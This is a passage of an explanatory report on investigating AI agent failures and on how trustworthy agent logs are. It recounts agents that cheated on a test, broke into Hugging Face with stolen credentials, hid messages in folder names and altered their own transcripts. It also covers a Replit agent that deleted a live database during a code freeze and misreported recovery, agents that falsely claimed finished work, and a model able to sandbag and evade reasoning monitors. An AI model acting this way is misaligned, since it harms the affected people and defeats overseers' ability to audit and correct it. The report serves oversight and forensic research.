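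Severity tiers cut the work by 99% in the example and still find most of the harm, but they depend on somebody ranking the actions correctly in advance. Most companies would probably put installing a software package in the bottom tier, yet METR found that to build their message board, OpenAI's agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Tiers also rank actions one at a time. Most entries on that board were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and no single piece would have looked harmful.

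The second detector does best in the table, but only because the example assumes the two detectors make different mistakes. If a company builds both on the same model, the second may well confirm many of the first one's false alarms. The workload would then climb back towards a million alarms a day.

### Reading the evidence from July

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best public test of what happens when outsiders read agents' records in bulk. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Even if the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read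 them all.

The investigators also had part of a copy of the message board. They worked directly with about 1.2 million of the full copy's roughly 20 million files and directories. They could narrow the copy down this far because the agents began their messages with "zz", apparently to put them at the top of a reverse alphabetical list. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators checked that the other 18.8 million entries didn't look like deliberate communication. The 1.2 million contained roughly 6,000 files in pieces, 63,000 ordinary messages, and some entries that nobody could classify.

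The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI. Sol searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, looked up the surrounding text and wrote reports. The investigators read the reports and checked excerpts by hand where they could.

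The machine-written summary reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so they were also too long to read. METR says its researchers didn't have time to take in much of the analysis from the searches on joint projects and team structures. The same happened with the search for agents evading security checks when they ran it on all the transcripts.

Sol was also an awkward choice of reader, because it had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Sol made ordinary errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging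 Face repository under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another analysis agent, reviewing that kind of behaviour, suggested that the first analysis agent had overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the proposal.

METR noticed no case of Sol lying, but its researchers aren't confident that they would have caught one. Matias and Zhang argue more broadly that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, gives models incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to reduce the problem.

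Choosing which transcripts to read caused as much trouble as reading them. For the first two visits, OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion and supplied the transcripts it found, about 285 in all. The investigators suspected that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for any agent that had touched the message board, and this larger set covered a bit over 90% of the activity there. The investigators discovered only then that some agents had altered their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

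The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of some joint project. They later realised that it was usually the name of an agent, which had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. By the end of the second visit, they had the whole message board and had written two drafts of their report, but they still didn't know who one of the board's main organisers was.

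Still, the AI reading let the investigators establish how many agents took part, what they were trying to do and how the attack grew out of an effort to cheat in a test. In a random sample of 100 messages, a Sol agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. The results are reliable enough for the main outline but weaker on individual episodes, especially those where the agents' motives matter. Later models may read better, but someone would still need to check them, and that person's time doesn't grow with the number of agents.

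### The trail behind every US share order

US securities regulators already search a record hundreds of times larger than the one in the invented example. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and options on US markets, took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). That is about 610 billion per trading day. In 2016, its designers had planned for 58 billion records a day.

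In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ordered the exchanges to build the CAT because its older data sources were hard to combine. Some covered only one market, and electronic blue sheets, the system regulators used to request data from brokers, contain only completed trades. The CAT, which the exchanges declared complete in July 2024, also covers orders that never led to a trade. Exchanges and brokers report when an order starts, where they send it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it.

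An order may pass through several firms, each with its own numbering, and the CAT links their records in what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy shares. The broker records the order as A17 and passes it to a second broker, which records that it received A17 and assigns its own number, B203. The second broker sends the order to an exchange, which records B203 and completes the trade. The central database matches the numbers from one firm to the next and gives all the records a common identifier. A regulator who finds any record in the chain can then retrieve the others.

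This works only if the records share what the SEC calls "key fields", such as the order number that one firm sends and the next firm receives. When older sources lacked such fields, regulators sometimes had to link the records by hand.

The search also depends on knowing what to search for. In spoofing, a trader places orders he intends to cancel, to mislead others about how many buyers or sellers there are. Software can look for a customer who places large sell orders, buys after the price falls and then cancels the sell orders, all within seconds. Every part of that description corresponds to a field in the database. Investigators still have to establish intent, but they start with a short list of suspects instead of 154 trillion events.

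The CAT is expensive. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from storing and processing more data than anyone had anticipated. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, after a series of cuts to what the system keeps and does:

- In 2025 the SEC allowed the operator to delete data after five years instead of six. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the operator also no longer has to link orders provisionally by the day after a trade, and has until the fifth day to deliver the final links.
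- In March 2026 the SEC cut the retention period to three years, and to six months for market makers' options quotes. Mondaq's *The CAT’s New Diet* puts the savings from storage alone at $23.5 million to $32 million a year.
- The same decision ended the reporting of messages that the exchanges had rejected, as the SEC announced in Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026).

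On 20 November 2026 the SEC, which still considers the database necessary, proposed to take control of it. According to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), the SEC would repeal the 2012 rule, have exchanges and brokers report to the SEC or a body it designates, and pay its own costs with money from Congress. The public has 60 days to comment after formal publication. In *Letting the CAT in*, Katten expects the reporting format and the method of linking orders to stay much the same.

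### Why an agent's actions are harder to search

The CAT shows that a record can be useful even when it is too large to read. Regulators don't read its 610 billion events a day, and they don't need to. Parts of an agent's log could work in the same way. For example, the structured records that Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would put a refund's amount, order number and approver in fixed fields. Software could then check every refund against its approval without using the transcript.

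The July investigation also had problems that better record-keeping would have solved. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from places where an agent had checked a clock. In their tests the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The CAT requires synchronised clocks and a timestamp on every event. Software around an agent could easily record the time too, and it could attach an identifier to each message that another agent could later read. In July the closest thing to such an identifier was the agents' habit of writing "zz", and the investigators were lucky that the agents kept to it.

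Other differences are harder to remove. The meaning of an agent's action often depends on text elsewhere in the run, whereas an order to buy 500 shares means the same thing whichever broker sends it. A field for the web address would have shown that Anthropic's model was submitting visa forms on the real site, but no fixed field could show whether the contents of a form were true. In July, OpenAI's agents put their messages in folder names, so a field for messages would have stayed empty.

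There are also few settled definitions of misconduct by agents. Whether an action is a "control incident", the US agencies' term, depends on whether anyone instructed the agent to take it, so someone has to read the instructions to find out. A trader who spoofs imitates real buying or selling and so leaves a recognisable pattern of orders, but agents looking for a way around a test may try hundreds of methods that nobody has seen before.

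Costs are a rough measure of the gap. Dividing the CAT's first 2025 budget by its 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, while METR's model use came to about $300 per transcript. These figures cover different work. The CAT's budget excludes the regulators' own analysts, and the investigators spent part of their credits on the message board and examined unusually long runs in unusual depth. Even so, a company couldn't simply apply METR's method to every run its agents make, since 100,000 runs at $300 each would cost $30 million.

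A company could sensibly use the CAT's methods for payments, deletions, changes to access rights and other actions with a fixed form. It would need AI models to read the text of the rest, and the CAT's success doesn't show how well the models do that.

### Storage and privacy

Structured records of agents' actions take up little storage space. At the 512 bytes per action that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a billion actions a day would take up about 190 terabytes a year, which would fit on ten large hard disks. Full transcripts need much more space, particularly if they include screenshots. The software around an agent normally resends the whole history of the run to the model at every step, so a log that saves every input in full stores the same text many times. If a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the transcript is a million tokens long, but such a log will contain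 about 500 million. Saving only what is new at each step avoids most of this repetition.

Privacy is a more serious limit. The original plan for the CAT required the exchanges to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. The SEC exempted them from collecting the most sensitive of these in 2020 and most of the rest in 2025. In January 2026 it made the change permanent and allowed them to delete the data they already held. After these changes, PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* still quoted the groups' concern about "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy.

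Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers because the CAT gives each customer an anonymous identifier, but they have to ask the broker who the customer is. Separate fields for names and addresses made it possible to remove most of the personal data while keeping most of the record's value.

An agent's transcript has no such fields to remove. At the furniture shop, a customer's name may appear in her complaint, her address in the order record, and her living room in a photograph of the broken chair. Filters can remove personal details automatically, but as with the detector, even a low error rate produces many errors across so many actions. If one action in ten in the invented example contained a personal detail, a filter that removed 99.9% of them would still leave 100,000 in the log every day.

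Many people who appear in such a log never chose to use an agent. Someone who emails a friend can't know that the friend's agent reads the inbox and that a company stores what it reads. Transcripts may also contain passwords and access keys. In July one of OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the message board, so anyone who stole a full copy of the board would probably have had them too.

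A company can reduce these risks by keeping structured records for years and full transcripts for only a few weeks. It can also keep transcripts longer for runs its detector has flagged. But if the detector misses a failure, the company will delete the transcript of that run on schedule.

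## Logs produced by the system being investigated

Even if a company keeps the right transcript and someone reads all of it, the transcript may not match what happened. An aircraft's data recorder takes its readings from sensors, so a pilot can press the wrong pedal but can't write the rudder value that the recorder stores. In an agent's log, the agent's model produces some of the entries, and software run by the company under investigation usually produces the rest. The log is therefore partly testimony, and its value depends on whoever produced it, who may also be responsible for the failure.

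Aviation records also contain testimony, because a cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' own words. A captain who announces that the landing gear is down may be wrong, but investigators can check because the flight data recorder stores the gear's position. Regulators, not the airline, decide what that recorder must store. Investigators of AI agents likewise need to check what the people and systems involved said against a record that those people and systems didn't write.

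### Four kinds of entry

Suppose the furniture shop's agent ends its run with a report to the manager: "I checked the order history and found no earlier refund." During the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that nobody had refunded the chair before, so a refund was due. A detailed harness log shows that the order service returned eleven lines and the harness passed on only eight. The payment service belongs to another company, and its own records show two £180 refunds a week apart.

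The table ranks these four kinds of entry from most to least reliable.

| Kind of entry | Who produces it | Who could falsify it or leave something out |
|---|---|---|
| The outside service's records | Another company's software | That company, or an intruder in its systems |
| The harness's record of tool calls | Software that the operator runs | The operator, its software supplier, or an agent that gains control of the harness |
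| Written reasoning | The model, mostly before it acts | The model, its developer (if customers get only a summary) and the operator that stores it |
| The agent's account of its actions | The model, usually afterwards | The model, anyone who planted text in its input, and the operator that stores it |

The payment service comes first because neither the agent nor the shop can normally edit its records. It also has no obvious reason to hide a refund, though it might if its own software had paid twice by mistake. Agents can also break into an outside service, as they did at Hugging Face in July. The service's records show that it paid but don't explain why the agent asked it to.

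The harness log ranks second because ordinary software records each call as it passes, regardless of the model's later account. But the shop controls that software, so an outsider has to trust the shop's assurance that nobody has changed it.

The model writes the other two kinds of log, its reasoning and its closing report. The reasoning is slightly better evidence because the model writes most of it before acting, while the closing report goes to the person who will judge the result. Neither can prove that a refund took place, though the reasoning may suggest why the agent requested one.

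### Agents' accounts of their own actions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" but had never run the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported creating pull request 117, a proposal to merge new code into a shared project, but its log contained only commands that read information. Some agents reported exact figures, such as 39 modified files, when their logs showed only a few changes.

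These comparisons assume the log is complete. If an agent had created the pull request in a way the harness didn't record, its report would look false even though it was true.

It is hard to tell how common false reports are. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which users found that an agent had misdescribed its own actions, or 10.3% of its sample. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged. At least some of these cases come from an online forum where people post about failures they notice, so the figure isn't a rate for agents in general. Tang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), searched 20,574 sessions with coding agents for misbehaviour. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour they found, not 22.58% of all sessions.

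Anthropic now tests its models for false claims to have completed a task. It also acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents started by another agent) without verifying them. A manager may therefore receive a confident report from an agent that neither did the work nor checked it.

The best-known false report came from a coding agent made by the software company Replit. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the agent during a "code freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the system back could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

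SaaStr describes this as an attempt to conceal the deletion. Lemkin's comments to Fortune left open a simpler explanation, that the model had no information about the recovery options. The difference matters for blame, but in either case Lemkin would have given up on data that still existed if he had believed the agent.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced an apology in which it admitted running commands without permission and panicking when database queries came back empty. The same model produced this apology and the claim about the rollback, although the apology may seem more believable because it admits fault. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and anyone with access to the database could have checked it. The panic has no such confirmation, so an investigator who recorded it as the cause would be relying on the agent's word alone.

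### Written reasoning

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by asking the model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Results vary widely. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time (cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, 2026). *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports more favourable results. It covers 10,506 cases in which 12 models that anyone can download followed a misleading hint. The model left the hint unacknowledged in both its reasoning and its answer in only 11.8% of these cases.

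The two results come from different models, and the method of grading also matters. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate at which reasoning acknowledged the real influence was 69.7% under one grading method and 82.6% under another, so none of these percentages alone measures how reliable written reasoning is. In the study of 12 models, though, someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in more than half of the cases, so a log without the reasoning loses a lot of evidence.

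Hints are also an unusually hard test, because a model can use one without writing anything about it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Scott Emmons and Sydney Von Arx, each with colleagues, noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be accurate when the model needs it to complete the task. This applies to long tasks, such as a break-in that takes hours, because the agent needs to write things down to keep track of what it has tried.

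The July transcripts fit this pattern. METR learned from the agents' reasoning that the agents had recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to help the other agents cheat. A list of commands would not have revealed what they thought of the attack or why they joined it.

Boppana and colleagues found in 2026 that a model may keep writing out reasoning after it has settled on an answer. An investigator could mistake that later text for the cause of the decision.

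In October 2025 the evidence about the leading models was fairly encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when working on difficult problems. The researchers warned that they had not tested how the measures would perform on a model that deliberately evades scrutiny.

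Less than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. Astra's system card, a longer technical document, calls the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

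OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less often, but if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could also come from reasoning that reveals less. Readers can't distinguish these explanations from the number of flags alone.

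Future models may put even less of their reasoning into words. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard.

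When the reasoning in a transcript describes a plan to cheat, it is strong evidence, particularly if the agent then carries out the plan. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, and it is weaker for Astra than it was for Sol.

### Missing entries and altered records

The harness's record of tool calls doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but it can still be wrong if the harness is badly built. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a company's files, is supposed to leave an entry in the audit log whenever it reads a file for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file without leaving an entry.

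Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Korman could keep a file out of the audit log by asking Copilot to summarise it without including a link to it. The file appeared in the log when he asked only for a summary.

Reports differ slightly on what was missing. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an entry that lacked the file's name. Either way, a hospital searching its log for everyone who had opened a patient's file would not have found that request.

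An employee who wanted to copy confidential files before joining a competitor could have used the fault on purpose. But Korman came across it while trying to produce normal log entries for a product test, so other users had probably triggered it by accident. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had told Microsoft about it a year earlier. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August 2025, and a later test by Office 365 for IT Pros found the right file details in the log. Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to inform customers, whose older logs may have unmarked gaps.

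Users had no access to Copilot's log, but how they worded a request still affected what it recorded. Microsoft may have generated the log entry from the links in Copilot's answer rather than from the opening of the file, though the published accounts don't establish the cause. Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. Some changes to an agent's settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation, so an investigator might not be able to tell who had changed the agent before it failed.

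Agents had altered tool records in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined after the July 2026 incident, and all of the alterations were small tests. Ordinary gaps were much more common. Most of the transcripts lacked small segments of an agent's activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset, and an unknown number of transcripts ended early. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had.

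The investigators also had to reconstruct the time of each action. Small errors in those times hardly affect the broad history of an attack that lasted days, but they can matter a great deal when determining which of two agents found a password first, or whether one agent acted before or after reading another's message.

### What a hash chain detects

Many proposals for better agent logs include a hash chain, which makes later changes to a log detectable. Each entry in the chain stores a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it.

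In a toy version with three refunds, each entry stores the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so it stores 0. An entry's own fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the stored fingerprint by 31, adding the refund amount and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Refund | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | This entry's own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £180 | 0 | 180 |
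| 2 | £45 | 180 | 625 |
| 3 | £60 | 625 | 435 |

Suppose someone changes the first refund to £80. The first entry's fingerprint is now 80, but the second entry still stores 180, so a checker sees the mismatch. The forger can change the stored 180 to 80, but that changes the second entry's fingerprint to 525, which doesn't match the 625 stored in the third. If he also changes the stored 625 to 525, the log is consistent again, but the last fingerprint is now 335. Anyone who kept a copy of the original, 435, will know somebody has rewritten the log.

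The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing £180 to £1,180 leaves the last three digits the same and so changes no fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

The last entry is a weak point even in a real chain, because no later entry stores its fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions, and the chain alone revealed every edit except the one to the final entry. They catch edits to the final entry by giving each batch of 100 entries a combined fingerprint. Neither method detects a company that keeps two complete versions of its log and shows them to different people, because each version is internally consistent. To detect that, someone has to store the combined fingerprints where the company can't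 change them.

A hash chain doesn't verify that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the shop refunds £180 and a software fault records £80, the chain calculates its fingerprints from £80 and every later check succeeds. If an employee then corrected the entry to £180, the next check would fail.

The chain also can't reveal an action that never reached the logger. If an agent makes a fourth refund by a route that bypasses the recorder, the entries for the other three still fit together. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system protects the events it records but doesn't guarantee that it records every event. They also warn that nobody can trust the entries a machine writes after an intruder takes control of it.

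These limits matter because regulators are starting to expect such logs. In a report that followed an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find that regulators and standards bodies are converging on requiring logs to be automatic, tamper-evident, and comprehensive enough to reconstruct what an agent decided and did. A hash chain meets only the requirement for tamper evidence. The report also says an IBM framework makes audit logs "tamper-proof", which is too strong a word for a method that detects changes but doesn't prevent them.

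### Horizon and the SilkAir recorders

Older records have the same weakness, and UK courts trusted one of them for years. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of Post Office branches from 1999. When a branch had less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office usually held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. The Post Office was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

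Some of the figures were already wrong when Horizon recorded them. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded four transfers instead of one, leaving her accounts £24,000 out. A hash chain would have preserved all four transfers as Horizon had recorded them.

In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could create false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, could insert transactions into those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A hash chain might have exposed changes to old entries, but it would have accepted an inserted transaction as a new entry. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed convictions of subpostmasters prosecuted over such shortfalls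 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

In the Post Office Horizon cases, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and subpostmasters seldom had a second record to check against Horizon's. A person who disputes an agent's log may be in the same position if the company that wrote the log also holds all the evidence that could contradict it.

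Flight recorders can be incomplete too, because a crew can cut the power to a voice recorder by pulling its circuit breaker. On SilkAir flight 185, which crashed in Indonesia in December 1997, both recorders stopped before the final dive, the voice recorder several minutes before it. The NTSB thought someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, while the Indonesian investigators could not establish why it stopped. But both teams also had radar data and the wreckage, which did not depend on either recorder.

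The Horizon and SilkAir cases weaken the claim that agent logs are uniquely untrustworthy. They also show why investigators need a second source that the people under investigation did not produce.

### Records outside the agent's control

A company can start by moving the log out of the agent's reach. The harness can send each entry to a separate machine that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, and the agent gets no credentials for that machine. If the agent later takes over its own environment, the entries already sent are safe. This setup is cheap and reproduces an important feature of the flight recorder, its separation from the systems it monitors.

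Separation protects the log from the agent but not from the company, which still decides what the harness records. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder inside a protected part of the processor that can prove to an outsider which version of the software is running. An investigator could then check that the company hadn't replaced the recorder with one that ignores certain actions. They leave this for future work. This check would not have helped in the Copilot case if the approved software contained the fault.

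The company can also give a third party custody of the evidence, most simply by depositing only its fingerprints. A timestamping authority can certify that a fingerprint existed at a certain time, or the company can add it to a public log that others monitor. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that this costs about $2.30 per 100,000 actions on one of the cheaper networks. They say that a company doesn't need a blockchain for internal audits, and that two firms that have agreed on an auditor may find the other methods simpler. A blockchain is most useful when organisations have a dispute and haven't already agreed whom to trust.

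A fingerprint can't replace a lost log. If the company deletes its records or refuses to hand them over, the investigator has only 32 bytes that prove a record once existed. She needs a third party to hold a full copy. The copy can be encrypted with a different key for each entry, so that the company can unlock three relevant entries out of a thousand without exposing its customers' other data. If the company refuses to unlock them, someone needs the power to compel it, and that depends more on the investigator's authority than on the log.

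Separation and custody don't guarantee that a log's entries are true, so investigators have to check the log against the other party's records. At the furniture shop, an investigator could compare the harness's list of refunds with the payment service's list. A refund on both lists almost certainly took place. If a refund appears only in the harness's log, it may have failed, or the entry may be false. If it appears only in the payment service's records, the logger missed it, and a hash chain can't detect that kind of omission.

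METR used a version of this method when it traced messages on the agents' board back to the transcripts. The messages it couldn't trace helped it estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The board was an imperfect second source because the agents could write to it. METR found that some agents had tried to edit or delete messages. It saw no attempt succeed, but couldn't rule out that some had.

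Two parties' records are easier to match if the parties can recognise the same action in both. Bengio and colleagues describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs every web request it sends, so that a website can verify that the request came from that agent. If the website keeps the signature, OpenAI could not plausibly deny the request later, even if its own log did not record it.

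The method fails when no other party has a record. An agent that deletes files on its operator's computer may leave no record anywhere else, and a small website may delete its access logs before anyone asks for them. But many actions that harm outsiders leave records in those outsiders' systems. The State Department's website should have its own record of when each visa form from Anthropic's model arrived, and an investigator could check Anthropic's transcripts against it to settle the disputed dates.

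## Runs that cannot be repeated exactly

Two independent records that agree can establish what an agent did, but not why. At the furniture shop, the harness log and the payment service both show two refunds for one chair. An investigator may suspect that the missing lines of the order record caused the second refund, which implies that the model would not have requested it if it had received all eleven lines. No log can confirm this, because logs record only what happened, and in this run the model did not receive all eleven lines.

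Air accident investigators cannot repeat a flight exactly either, but they can often use physics to test explanations of an accident. They put the recorded speeds and control positions into a mathematical model of the aircraft, change one value and calculate the result. Nobody has comparable equations for an AI model, and an agent may do something else when it is run again. If it does, the person investigating it has a record of what happened but no way to test an explanation for it.

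An AI model is a set of files, so a company can copy it, return it to its state just before the failure and run it many times. Nobody can do this with a crashed aircraft or its crew. In this respect, agents might be easier to investigate than aircraft, if someone has kept the model and lets the investigator use it.

### Playback, simulation and re-runs

People use "replay" for three different activities. One is playback, which means reading a recorded run again in order, without running the system. An investigator who steps through the shop's transcript sees eight lines of the order record arrive, then a refund request. She sees the same thing every time, so playback can suggest a cause but can't test it.

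Simulation means calculating what would have happened from recorded data and known laws. Suppose an airliner touched down at 80 metres per second with 1,500 metres of runway left, and ran off the end. The flight data recorder shows that it slowed by 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 1,600 metres. At the normal speed of 70 metres per second, the aircraft would have needed only 1,225 metres and would have stopped in time. Real simulations include wind, flaps and engine thrust, but they work on the same principle.

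Simulation reproduces a crew's behavior less reliably than an aircraft's. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 just after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia airport, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB had other pilots fly the scenario in a simulator to find out whether he could have reached a runway. They succeeded in about half of their attempts when they turned back immediately, but the single attempt that allowed 35 seconds for the crew to understand the situation failed. The simulated aircraft followed well-known aerodynamics, but the pilots differed from each other and knew in advance that the engines would stop.

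A re-run means running the system itself again from the same starting point. For an AI model, a re-run has to take the place of a simulation, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's next action without running it.

### Why a re-run may come out differently

In May 2026 the US standards institute NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Its report, as summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, lists obstacles to forensic work, including the difficulty of reproducing an incident when AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions.

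Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Even if an agent has a 98% chance of taking its most likely option at each of 50 steps, it will take that option at every step in only about 36% of runs. An operator can deal with this variation by saving and reusing the random seed, the starting number from which the software generates its draws.

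Two runs with the same input often differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. This happens because computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, and the rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

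An error this small rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost the same probability, it can change which one ranks highest. That token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so the two texts can diverge further. In an agent's run, this may eventually lead to a different tool call.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of addition changes between runs. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got an identical answer every time. It was testing an explanation many engineers had given, that the graphics chips that run AI models do thousands of calculations at once and might add up the results in whatever order they finish.

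The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can add up all the numbers for one request. When it is small, this would leave some parts idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several parts and combine the subtotals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so an agent's next action can depend on how many other people are using the server, even though the agent receives none of their text.

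To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

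The lab's fix makes the software add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones might have to process 1,000 items. Ordinary software divides them into as many portions as will keep the chip busy. The fixed version always uses blocks of 256, so it processes three full blocks and one of 232. With the fix, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

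The fix also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software. The lab attributes much of the delay to code it had not yet optimised. Other developers took up the method within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program that companies use to run models on their own servers, and presents that version as fast enough for high volumes of requests.

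The fix removes the effect of other users' requests, but a different chip or software version can still round differently. The host also has to be using the fix when the failure happens. If the furniture shop's AI provider was running ordinary software on the day of the second refund, nobody can recover the exact rounding afterwards. A company would have to accept slower service on every run to be able to repeat the rare one that goes wrong, and customers who rent a model can't make that choice for their provider.

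### Changes outside the model

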